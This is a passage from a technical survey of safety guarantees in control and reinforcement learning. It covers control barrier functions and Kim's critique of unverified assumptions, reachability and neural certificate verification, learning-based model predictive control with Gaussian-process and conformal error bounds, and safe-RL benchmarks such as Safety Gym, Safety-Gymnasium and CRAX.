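Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s, it now needs 50 metres to stop. The theorem about the 40-metre set is still true, but it assumes stronger braking than this car can manage. If the car brakes as hard as it can from 40 metres away, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

The barrier rule can lead to a crash even when the car starts with room to stop. Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the wall and brakes no harder than the rule requires. The rule delays braking because it assumes the car can later brake at 5 m/s², but the car can only manage 4 m/s². By the time the rule requires more than that, the car is doing 15 m/s about 26 metres from the wall and needs 28 metres to stop. It hits the wall at roughly 4.6 m/s.

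Ames and colleagues note a partial protection against model errors. If the barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, a system that leaves the set will return, because $h$ is negative there and the condition forces it to rise. The car lacks this protection. With less than 40 metres of road at 20 m/s, the condition requires braking harder than 5 m/s², which is the most its brakes can deliver. The engineer can add the protection by designing for 4 m/s² instead. The car then keeps 50 metres at 20 m/s, 10 more than before, and under full braking $h$ rises at a quarter of the car's speed. This works only if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². At 3.5 m/s², the car would need 57 metres.

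### Kim's critique

A valid theorem doesn't apply to a robot whose brakes differ from those in the model. Taekyung Kim, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, argues that many published guarantees have a more basic fault, because nobody has checked that the theorem's conditions hold even for the model. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) begins with a theorem that is correct but deliberately empty: if some controller keeps the system in a set forever, then the system stays in that set forever under that controller. Kim applies the theorem to a robot that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The robot's acceleration is limited to 1 m/s², so it cannot stop in time, yet it counts as safe because the theorem assumes that a safe controller exists.

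Papers on barrier functions can be circular in the same way, because the definition of a barrier function already requires that a suitable action exist at every state. Kim therefore separates candidates from valid barrier functions. A candidate is any smooth function whose non-negative region contains no collisions, such as the distance to an obstacle. It becomes valid only when someone shows that the robot's actual actuators can satisfy the inequality everywhere in the claimed set. An author who cites the theorem without showing this has assumed the safe controller they claim to provide.

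Distance alone is a common candidate, but it can lead the controller to demand more braking than the car has. Braking does not affect $\dot s$ directly, so engineers usually apply the barrier condition twice, with a gain $\alpha$ each time. For the car, this gives a set where $s \ge v/\alpha$, and at its edge the controller must brake by $\alpha v$. Brakes of 5 m/s² can do that only up to a speed of $5/\alpha$. To cover 20 m/s, the engineer must set $\alpha$ to 0.25 or less and accept a gap of at least 80 metres, twice what the car needs. With $\alpha = 1$, a gap of 20 metres is allowed at that speed, but the controller eventually demands 20 m/s² of braking.

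Kim next objects that many experiments model the robot as if it adopts any commanded velocity instantly. Such a robot has no inertia, so if it is not touching anything, it can avoid every fixed obstacle by stopping, and no certificate is needed. Robot arms are often modeled this way because a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint speeds. A paper may state its theorem for general systems, including those with inertia, and then test it on a robot modeled without inertia.

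Kim compared two controllers in 100 random trials per setting, in a 10-by-10-metre space with ten round obstacles. One controller used a barrier function, and the other used a naive rule that only forbade a predicted overlap one or two time steps ahead (0.01 or 0.02 seconds). A point robot without inertia and a three-joint arm never collided under either controller. For a robot with inertia and a 5 m/s² acceleration limit, the naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, even at a top speed of 1 m/s.

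The barrier controller did better with inertia, but its results depended on the gains. With gains of 1 or 2, it had no collisions at any top speed from 1 to 5 m/s. With gains of 5, it collided in up to 82% of trials. In some high-gain settings, it reached a point where no action was permitted in up to 8% of trials. Kim does not treat the collision-free settings as proved safe. A hundred trials without a collision show, at 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 3% per trial.

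### The crowd-navigation study

RL researchers often use a barrier function as a penalty during training, which Kim calls safety-informed rather than safe. A penalty makes a dangerous action less attractive, but the policy can still choose it. Kim trained two policies to steer a simulated robot through a crowd of moving obstacles. One had an ordinary reward and the other an extra reward for respecting a barrier condition. Kim then ran each policy with and without a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the barrier inequality. Each combination faced 500 held-out episodes at every crowd size. With 20 obstacles the results were:

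| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Barrier reward | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary reward, with filter | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Barrier reward, with filter | 90.2% | 9.8% |

If the episodes are independent, adding the filter to the ordinary policy reduced collisions by 8.6 percentage points, far more than chance would be likely to produce. The barrier reward's 3.8-point reduction could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from about 1 point worse to 8.5 points better. Kim accordingly calls that improvement modest.

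Even with the filter on, nearly one episode in ten ended in a collision, although this robot, too, had no inertia. A moving obstacle can hit a robot that is standing still. Kim adds that the constraints for several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that the controller acted only every tenth of a second, while the theorem assumes continuous control. The study therefore supports Kim's general point that adding a barrier inequality to a controller does not by itself establish the invariance the theorem guarantees. It compares only one pair of policies in one simulator, so it can't show how common the fault is in published work.

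Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on a deterministic system, any sufficiently large finite penalty for failure makes the optimal controller both safe and optimal for the original task. A trained policy does not inherit this guarantee, because training only approximates the optimal controller. They also concede that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

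### Errors of application

A control theorist can reply that none of this touches the theorems. Kim agrees that the central result is correct, and objects to authors who invoke it without verifying its conditions. Ames and colleagues had also dealt with the most common error seven years earlier. When limited actuators prevent the permitted region from being invariant, they look for a smaller set inside it, and they give a way to build one. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define

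$$h(x) = \text{the smallest clearance that the manoeuvre, started from } x \text{, would ever leave}.$$

For the car under full braking, the smallest clearance is $s - v^2/10$. Under mild conditions the theorem then applies, because the braking manoeuvre is the safe controller it requires. Kim's own recommendations are consistent with this reply: stating the set and operating range for which the claim holds, calling a function a candidate until somebody has verified it, and checking that the real actuators can always meet the inequality.

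The second part of the reply is that explicit assumptions can be checked. An engineer who reads "braking of at least 5 m/s²" knows what to measure, and knows that the proof no longer applies on a wet road. Inferring safety from a low collision rate in tests also requires an assumption, that future conditions will resemble the tested ones, but this is much harder to check by measurement. Explicit conditions also help researchers correct mathematical errors. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues correct a mistake in their 2024 theory about the property that a safe set must have.

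This reply succeeds completely for the car, but it is less reassuring for complicated machines. Measuring the brakes is an empirical test, so confidence in the final claim cannot exceed confidence in that measurement. The mathematical half of the check, which took one line for the car, can also take a great deal of work for such machines.

### The cost of computing safe sets

Reachability software usually stores $G$ on a grid, so it runs into Bellman's curse of dimensionality. With a hundred values for each variable, five state variables need ten billion grid points. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Bansal and colleagues describe ways around this limit for systems that split into smaller, partly overlapping subsystems, including quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. When a system can't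 be split exactly, an engineer can treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller.

Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid. It looks for a polynomial barrier function and proves that an expression is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Dawson and colleagues note that it works only for polynomial models and also scales poorly. A barrier function need not describe the largest safe set, so finding one can take less computation than solving the full reachability problem. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* adds that barrier functions remain difficult to construct for nonlinear systems in general.

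Lunardi and colleagues stress that a guarantee based on invariance is lost if the computed set is not exactly invariant, even if the approximation errs on the side of caution. For example, all cars between 50 and 60 metres from the wall and moving at 15 to 20 m/s can still stop in time, so this set lies entirely inside the viability kernel. But no car can stay in the set for even one second. Lunardi and colleagues therefore define broader classes of safe sets, which the system may leave for a limited number of steps if it can return. They suspect that such sets are easier to compute and certify, but they do not test this thoroughly.

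### Learned certificates

Since about 2018 many researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov or barrier functions, an approach Dawson and colleagues describe in their survey. The programmer samples many states, measures how badly the network violates each required condition there, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the violations, often while training the controller as well. The network can represent functions of almost any shape, so nobody has to guess a formula.

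Dawson and colleagues present the results as proofs that accompany the learned controller. In Kim's terms, however, training produces only a candidate. A network may satisfy the inequality at a million sampled states and violate it between two of them, so somebody still has to verify it over the whole region.

The leading verification method replaces curves with straight lines. Between 10 and 20 m/s, the car's stopping distance $v^2/10$ never exceeds $3v - 20$, so any car farther away than that is safe. The line overestimates the stopping distance most at 15 m/s, where it gives 25 metres instead of 22.5, so the method cannot show that a car 24 metres away at that speed is safe. Splitting the speed range at 15 m/s and drawing a separate line for each half reduces the largest error to about 0.6 metres and proves that this car is safe. A verifier does this for every nonlinear operation in a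 network, and keeps splitting the regions where the answer is unclear.

In Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one such program, the stability check for a box $B$ of states comes down to this condition. At every state in $B$ where $V(x) < \rho$, the next state $x'$ must lie in $B$ and satisfy

$$V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

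with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If $V$ is also zero at the target and positive elsewhere, every run that starts in $B$ with $V$ below $\rho$ stays there and converges to the target. The program can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor.

These methods have made verification much faster. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) compared their method with an older solver that reasons about the exact formulas. On identical networks, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds in two cases where the older solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds. In two others, it finished in 25 and 145 seconds, while the older solver ran out of time. But in the hardest case, it needed about three million regions and 36 minutes for a network with only two layers of 64 units. It needs more regions where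 the inequality only just holds, and a barrier function whose safe set covers nearly the whole viability kernel will have many such places.

Researchers have trained approximate barrier functions for systems with as many as 16 state variables, but Lunardi and colleagues point out that these functions have no formal guarantees. They add that the computation needed by methods that alternate between training and verification grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

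*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) gives an idea of the current scale. One of its benchmarks asks programs to verify a learned Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. To keep the calculation simple, the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a shallow neural network trained to imitate them. A successful verification is therefore a proof about the imitation. To extend it to the quadrotor's equations, one would need a bound on the imitation's error, and to extend it to a physical quadrotor, a bound on the error in the equations as well. Li and colleagues provide a version of the stability condition that can absorb such errors as a disturbance $w$:

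$$V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \psi(w), \qquad \psi(w) \le \kappa\rho.$$

Here $\psi(w)$ bounds how much a disturbance $w$ can raise $V$ in one step. The verifier can check the first inequality for every $w$ in a given range, but engineers have to measure the machine to establish that range.

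## Learning-based model predictive control

Underestimating a model's error can invalidate a safety proof, but a cautious bound on that error reduces performance. Over the past fifteen years or so, many control theorists have tried to let controllers learn from data what the model leaves out, while still proving that the controllers stay within their limits. Much of this work uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead at every step.

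### How the planner works

At each step an MPC controller measures the state and searches for the best sequence of $N$ actions. It applies the first action, discards the rest and starts again from the next measurement. In the form that Lunardi and colleagues give, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell_i(x_i,u_i) + \ell_N(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = \text{the measured state}, \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_N \in X_N.$$

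The sets $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and actions, so a limit such as "never above 400°F" is written directly into the problem. The last condition restricts which states the plan may end in.

The car that drives towards a wall shows why that condition matters. Suppose it plans one second ahead. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the wall, coasting for a second breaks no limit but leaves the car too close to stop. The planner can still find a permitted plan for the next second, so it only runs out of permitted plans some time after the crash has become unavoidable.

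The usual remedy is to make $X_N$ an invariant set, for example all states in which the car stands still clear of the wall. If a plan exists now, the controller can build one at the next step by dropping the first action and adding a final action that keeps the car in the set. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. But if the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s² and must be able to stop within its one-second plan, it can never drive faster than 5 m/s. Lunardi and colleagues note that such simple terminal sets make robots slow. A longer horizon also helps, but nobody knows in general how long it must be, and longer plans take longer to compute.

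### Tubes and tightened limits

Recursive feasibility also assumes that the machine goes where the model predicts. Tube MPC drops this assumption. Take the system

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad |w(k)| \le 0.1,$$

with the limit $|x| \le 1$. The controller plans a path $z$ as if there were no disturbance, $z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k)$, and applies

$$u(k) = v(k) - 0.5\,[x(k) - z(k)].$$

The second term steers the system back towards the plan. The deviation $e = x - z$ then obeys

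$$e(k+1) = 0.5\,e(k) + w(k),$$

so feedback halves the old error at each step while the disturbance adds at most 0.1. Starting from zero, the deviation can reach 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and it never exceeds

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.2.$$

The real state $x$ stays inside a tube of radius 0.2 around the planned state $z$, so keeping $|z| \le 0.8$ ensures that $|x| \le 1$. The planner must also reserve up to 0.1 of the action for corrections.

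Data can make the tube narrower. If measurements justify the bound $|w| \le 0.04$, the largest deviation is 0.08 and the planned state may go up to 0.92. But if $w$ can actually reach 0.2, the deviation can reach 0.4. A system meant to hold at 0.8 may then drift to 1.2, and one meant to hold at 0.92 may drift to 1.32.

Finite data alone cannot justify a hard bound on the disturbance. If a hundred independent disturbances all fall below 0.04, that is still consistent with larger ones occurring in up to about 3% of steps. The engineer has to add an assumption, and learning-based MPC methods differ mainly in which assumption they add.

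### One model for safety and another for performance

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011; journal version 2013), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, made their safety argument without relying on the learned model. Their controller uses two models. The first is linear, with a fixed bound $W$ on its error. The second adds a correction learned from data by any statistical method the engineer chooses. The controller runs each candidate plan through both models, using the learned one to calculate the plan's cost and the linear one to check whether the plan is allowed.

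The tightening grows along the plan. At the $i$-th predicted step, the limits shrink by

$$R_i = W \oplus (A+BK)W \oplus \dots \oplus (A+BK)^{i-1}W,$$

where $K$ is the feedback gain and $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. In the example above this gives limits of 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on towards 0.8, because each plan starts from the measured state. No amount of learning loosens them. If the data suggest that $w$ stays below 0.04, the controller can use that knowledge to choose a better path, but only within the old limits.

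Aswani and colleagues give two reasons for this caution. A badly fitted model cannot cause a violation, because the safety check never uses it, and putting a learned correction into the check could widen the tube. If the true error and the learned correction can each lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, they can differ by up to 0.2. The paper also proves that, with sufficiently varied data and a suitable learning method, the controller's actions converge in probability to those it would take if its cost function used the true model.

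In a single room, the controller saved up to 30% of heating and cooling energy on warm days and up to 70% on cooler ones, compared with the existing thermostat. In a seven-floor office building, a variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. These figures measure performance, but the quadrotor experiments bear more directly on safety. Aswani and colleagues deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned the wrong model, and the controller still kept the aircraft from hitting the ground. With the learning algorithm working normally, the same quadrotor caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person.

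The guarantee still depends on $W$. Aswani and colleagues call the existence of $W$ an unrestrictive assumption, since any continuous error is bounded when states and actions are bounded. That is true, but a controller needs a specific $W$. For a simulated jet-engine compressor with four state variables, they calculated $W$ from the true equations, which an engineer with a real compressor would not have, and added a "subjectively-chosen" safety margin.

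### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

Other researchers wanted learning to loosen the limits as well. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, which reviews work from a series of conference sessions that began in 2016, sorts the methods by what they learn and how they bound the error. Some of its main families are:

| What the controller learns | Source of the error bound | Typical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
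| Coefficients of a linear model | Statistics of the least-squares fit | Limits hold for every model within the bound |
| A neural-network model | A cap on how fast the network's output can change | Stability |
| A Gaussian-process model | The model's own standard deviation | Limits hold with a stated probability |
| A policy that imitates an MPC controller | The error of the imitation | Limits hold if the planner's margins absorb that error |
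| A policy from model-free RL | None | None built in |

Gaussian processes attracted control theorists because they report their own uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns, for every combination $z$ of state and action, a prediction $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$. The standard deviation is small near measured points and grows away from them. A kernel, which the designer chooses, determines how much a measurement at one point tells about another. If $g$ is the unknown part of the dynamics, the controller needs a factor $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

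$$|g(z) - \mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The tube can then be narrow where there are data and wide where there are none. The review illustrates the trade-off with a simulated car on bumpy ground, whose planner keeps the predicted speed plus $\beta\sigma$ below a limit. With $\beta = 0$, the car exceeded the limit. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduced the violations but worsened performance. Adding data from a previously unmeasured stretch of ground recovered some of the lost performance.

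Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined such a model with a Lyapunov function $V$ instead of MPC. Their algorithm starts with a controller that is stable in a small region. It lays a grid over the states and checks at each grid point that

$$\text{the upper bound on } V(x') \;<\; V(x) - L\tau,$$

where $x'$ is the next state, $\tau$ is the grid spacing and $L$ limits how much the result can change between grid points. The largest region that passes is, with high probability, one from which the system returns to its target. Inside it, the algorithm tries the action about which the model is most uncertain, provided that the next state stays in the region. It then updates the model, improves the policy and checks again, and the region grows.

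The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and a policy network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The prior model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown considerably and lay within the true one, and the pendulum never fell. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the grid requires a lot of computation for larger systems.

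Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, used the same kind of model in MPC. Their planner, SafeMPC, starts at the measured state and calculates an ellipsoid that contains the next state with high probability. It passes each ellipsoid through the model to get the next one, which it enlarges to cover the model's uncertainty and the approximations in the calculation. A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies in a known safe set, where a backup controller can take over. If the planner finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, similarly used plans that end in a safe set to check the actions of any learned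 controller and change them as little as possible.

Koller and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated pendulum. The method explored more of the state space as the planning horizon increased to four steps, but at five steps the accumulated uncertainty made the planner too cautious.

A longer version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added a simulated cart that balances a pole, with four state variables. It compared SafeMPC with a planner that enforced the limits only approximately and had no return path. The simpler planner failed in 87.5%, 10.4% and 18.7% of runs when it looked 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead, while SafeMPC failed in none. Each setting had 48 runs, so if the runs were independent, the result supports a failure rate below about 6% for SafeMPC. SafeMPC performed worse at shorter horizons. At 10 steps, its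 final cost was about four times that of the other planner's successful runs, but at 15 steps the two were nearly equal.

These results provide little evidence about the statistical error bound. The comparison planner lacked both a fallback and a return path, and either absence could explain the difference. The backup controller also came from the cart's true equations, linearised around the upright position.

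### The dispute over the constants

For Gaussian processes, Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues take the factor from a theorem:

$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ bounds the measurement noise, and $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements could reveal about the function. The constant $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $g$, which is small for low, smooth functions and large for tall or jagged ones. In their experiments, both groups replaced the whole formula with $\beta = 2$ because the theoretical value was too conservative. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that, with this choice, the stability condition holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly across all states.

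The substitution can make the intervals much too narrow. If $\lambda = 0.1$, $\gamma_n = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\beta = B + 1.2$, so a factor of 2 is large enough only if $B$ is at most 0.8. If $B$ is 5, then $\beta$ is 6.2, and the intervals should be about three times as wide.

In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) name both papers among those that use a constant factor. They write that such heuristics may work in practice but lose every guarantee based on the theorem, and that these guarantees were a main reason for using Gaussian processes. They also see no principled way to derive a constant factor from properties of a real machine. Without the theorem, the evidence that the method is safe comes from simulations in which a pendulum stayed upright.

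Fiedler and colleagues offered a less conservative formula:

$$\beta_N = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det(K_N + \bar\lambda I) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

The theorem replaces $\gamma_n$, a worst case over all possible data sets, with a quantity that the engineer can calculate from the measurements actually taken. The matrix $K_N$ holds the kernel's values for each pair of measured points, $R$ bounds the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is a constant of at least 1. This removes much of the reason for using a heuristic. But the bound still depends on $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues concede that it can be difficult to find a value that is large enough without being too conservative. The theorem also assumes that the engineer has chosen the right kernel, whereas engineers usually tune the kernel on the same data.

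Data cannot show that a proposed $B$ is large enough, only that it is too small, because a function may have a narrow spike between two measured points that raises its norm without changing the measurements.

Researchers pursued this argument furthest in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller's settings by trial on the real machine and uses the same kind of bound to decide which settings are safe to try. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) concludes that deriving $B$ from reasonable prior knowledge currently seems impossible in practically relevant cases. A value that is too small easily leads to unsafe trials, while one that is too large can leave the algorithm with no new settings it may try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) recalls numerical experiments in which heuristic factors led to significant violations of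 the bounds even in fairly benign cases.

One proposed remedy bases safety on a bound on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If a setting has a safety margin of at least 0.5 and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit, every setting within 0.25 of it is safe. Engineers may find a Lipschitz constant easier to judge than a norm.

Supporters of the norm-based approach have replied by estimating the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) drops the assumption that the user knows a tight bound in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that uses an overestimate of the norm. It also objects that Lipschitz constants and noise bounds are just as unknown, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. This reply is fair, but the problem of the spike remains, because any finite-data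 estimate of the norm needs a further assumption about which functions are plausible. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* leaves the user to decide which assumptions are reliable.

### Conformal bounds and control from camera images

Conformal prediction avoids both constants. The engineer sets aside $n$ measured prediction errors, sorts them by size and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

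A new error stays below this value with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the shape of the unknown function, provided the new error is exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely.

For a plan of 20 steps with a total failure probability of 10%, each step can have a failure probability of at most 0.5%, which requires at least 199 stored errors. If the largest of exactly 199 stored errors is 0.04, a planner for the one-dimensional system above can use the limit of 0.92 and will keep $|x| \le 1$ for 20 steps with at least 90% probability, whereas the original hard constraint had to hold at every step with certainty.

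In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to robots that see only camera images and are not given their state or equations of motion. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change the list. A third network estimates the shape of the prediction error, and conformal prediction sets its size. The planner optimises a path and its feedback together, so that the whole tube stays in the permitted region. The physical limits have no formula in terms of the compressed numbers, so a trained classifier marks the forbidden region, with a conformal margin for its mistakes.

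The team tested the planner in simulation on 35 random start and goal conditions per task. The share of runs that respected the limits was:

| Task | With the tube | Same planner without the tube | Filter based on learned reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm with a joint-angle limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper that must stay below 9 cm | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% | 37.1% |

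The tube clearly improved the results in the second and third tasks, and it added at most about a tenth of a second to each step's computation. But 35 safe runs out of 35 support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 8%. The researchers also stretched a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the planner without the tube or safety limits, so the safety results come only from simulation.

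Exchangeability is hard for a controller to satisfy because the planner chooses which states the robot visits, and these may differ from the states in the stored data. If the learned model is too optimistic about some manoeuvre, the planner will tend to choose it, and the errors there may be larger than usual. Nath and colleagues address this by collecting the stored errors from runs with varied starts and goals and by keeping the tube within familiar states. They present these measures as support for the assumption but do not prove that it holds while the planner is in control. An engineer can monitor the assumption by counting how often new errors exceed the bound, although on a real robot the first large error may already cause a collision.

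## Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning

Every method in the previous section relied on a model whose error researchers could try to bound. Model-free RL algorithms adjust a neural-network policy directly from trial runs. This leaves no model on which to base a proof, so RL researchers measure safety instead. Since 2019 they have usually counted violations in a simulator and called a policy safe if the average number per run stays within a fixed limit.

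### A price on violations

The benchmarks pose constrained Markov decision processes, the problems with a budget for expected cost. An action often costs 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. If $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under a policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the budget, the task is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

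A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation has to guess which penalty will lead to acceptable behaviour. With a constraint, OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted by Packt Hub, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

The Lagrangian method treats the penalty as a price $\lambda$ and adjusts it during training. The policy maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,[J_c(\pi) - d]$, while the price follows

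$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[J_c(\pi) - d]\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose that the budget is 25 and that the best reward a robot can earn with an average of $c$ violations per run is $20\sqrt{c}$. At a price of 1 the robot does best with 100 violations, so the price rises. At a price of 4 it does best with about 6, so the price falls. It settles at 2, where the robot chooses 25.

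In real training, the policy takes time to respond to a new penalty weight. While the policy adapts, the weight keeps rising, overshoots and has to come down again, much as delay made the MIT rule oscillate. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) lists oscillation and constraint violations among the practical weaknesses of such methods. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel took a remedy from control engineering. The rule that updates the weight is an integral controller, because it adds up past errors. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, which turned the rule into a PID controller, a type factories have used for decades.

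### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method gives no guarantee for the policies that the agent tries on the way to its final price. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, aims to keep the agent near its budget at every update. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta,$$

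where $D$ measures how differently the two policies act. CPO cannot try out every candidate, so it estimates both totals from the current policy's runs, and these estimates are reliable only for similar policies. Achiam and colleagues proved that if each update solves the estimated problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

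$\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

The bound can permit a large excess over the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If each violation counts as 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once $\epsilon_c$ passes about 0.07.

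CPO as implemented also departs from the theorem's conditions. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the distance $D$ with a quadratic one, estimates them all from a limited sample, and has to invert a very large matrix. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, note that these approximations can lead to inappropriate updates. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit and no permitted step would bring it back within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

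### Safety Gym

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that RL agents would increasingly have to train in the real world, because simulators could not capture things like interaction with people. They therefore proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration and released a set of tasks for measuring progress on it. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

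Safety Gym has 18 environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. A point-shaped robot, a small car or a four-legged walker has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box. The robot commits a violation when it enters a marked hazard zone, touches a fragile vase, or hits a pillar or a moving object. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is 25 violations.

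Achiam had helped develop both CPO and the benchmark, on which CPO exceeded the safety limit in nearly every environment. Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, stayed closer to the limit. The theorem behind CPO was still correct, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei attributed the violations to approximation errors.

That ranking holds for a budget of 25. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) set the budget to zero on seven tasks from Safety Gym's successor. On all seven, CPO completed a larger share of episodes without any violation than the Lagrangian version of PPO did. But CPO's average reward was negative on five, so it had become safe largely by sacrificing task performance.

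### Two policies with the same average

Suppose one policy commits 25 violations in every 1,000-step episode. A second policy commits none in 39 out of 40 episodes, but violates the constraint at all 1,000 steps of the fortieth. Both average 25 violations per episode, so both meet an average budget of 25, but neither meets a hard constraint.

The benchmark gives the same cost score to a policy that violates the constraint for part of every trip and to one that violates it rarely but for the whole trip. Which policy is preferable depends on what a violation is. The two are about equally bad if it means wear on a gearbox, but they may not be if it means driving on the pavement.

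A finite test may not even measure the second policy's average accurately. A test of 128 episodes would include about 3 bad ones on average. The measured average is below 25 in about 60% of such tests, and about 4% of them contain no violations.

Discounting is another difference between the theory and the benchmark scores. CPO's theorem limits the discounted cost, but benchmark tables usually report the undiscounted count of violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 adds less than a hundredth as much to the discounted cost as one at the start.

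### Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX

Safety Gym depended on a software package that its maintainers stopped supporting after 2021. Ji and colleagues, at Peking University, rebuilt the benchmark as Safety-Gymnasium and added robots with speed limits, tasks for several agents, camera-based tasks and a pair of robotic hands. They also published 16 algorithms in a common format and tested them across 54 environments. By then other researchers were already using cost constraints to make language models less toxic.

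In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name that runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor. At its peak it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken close to a year with the older software.

It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, and in another a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500 million steps, ten times over from different random starting points, and called the result safe if the average cost stayed below 25. Some of their results over the 24 combinations of task and level were:

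| Method | Within the budget | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores costs | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 96% | 2 of 24 |
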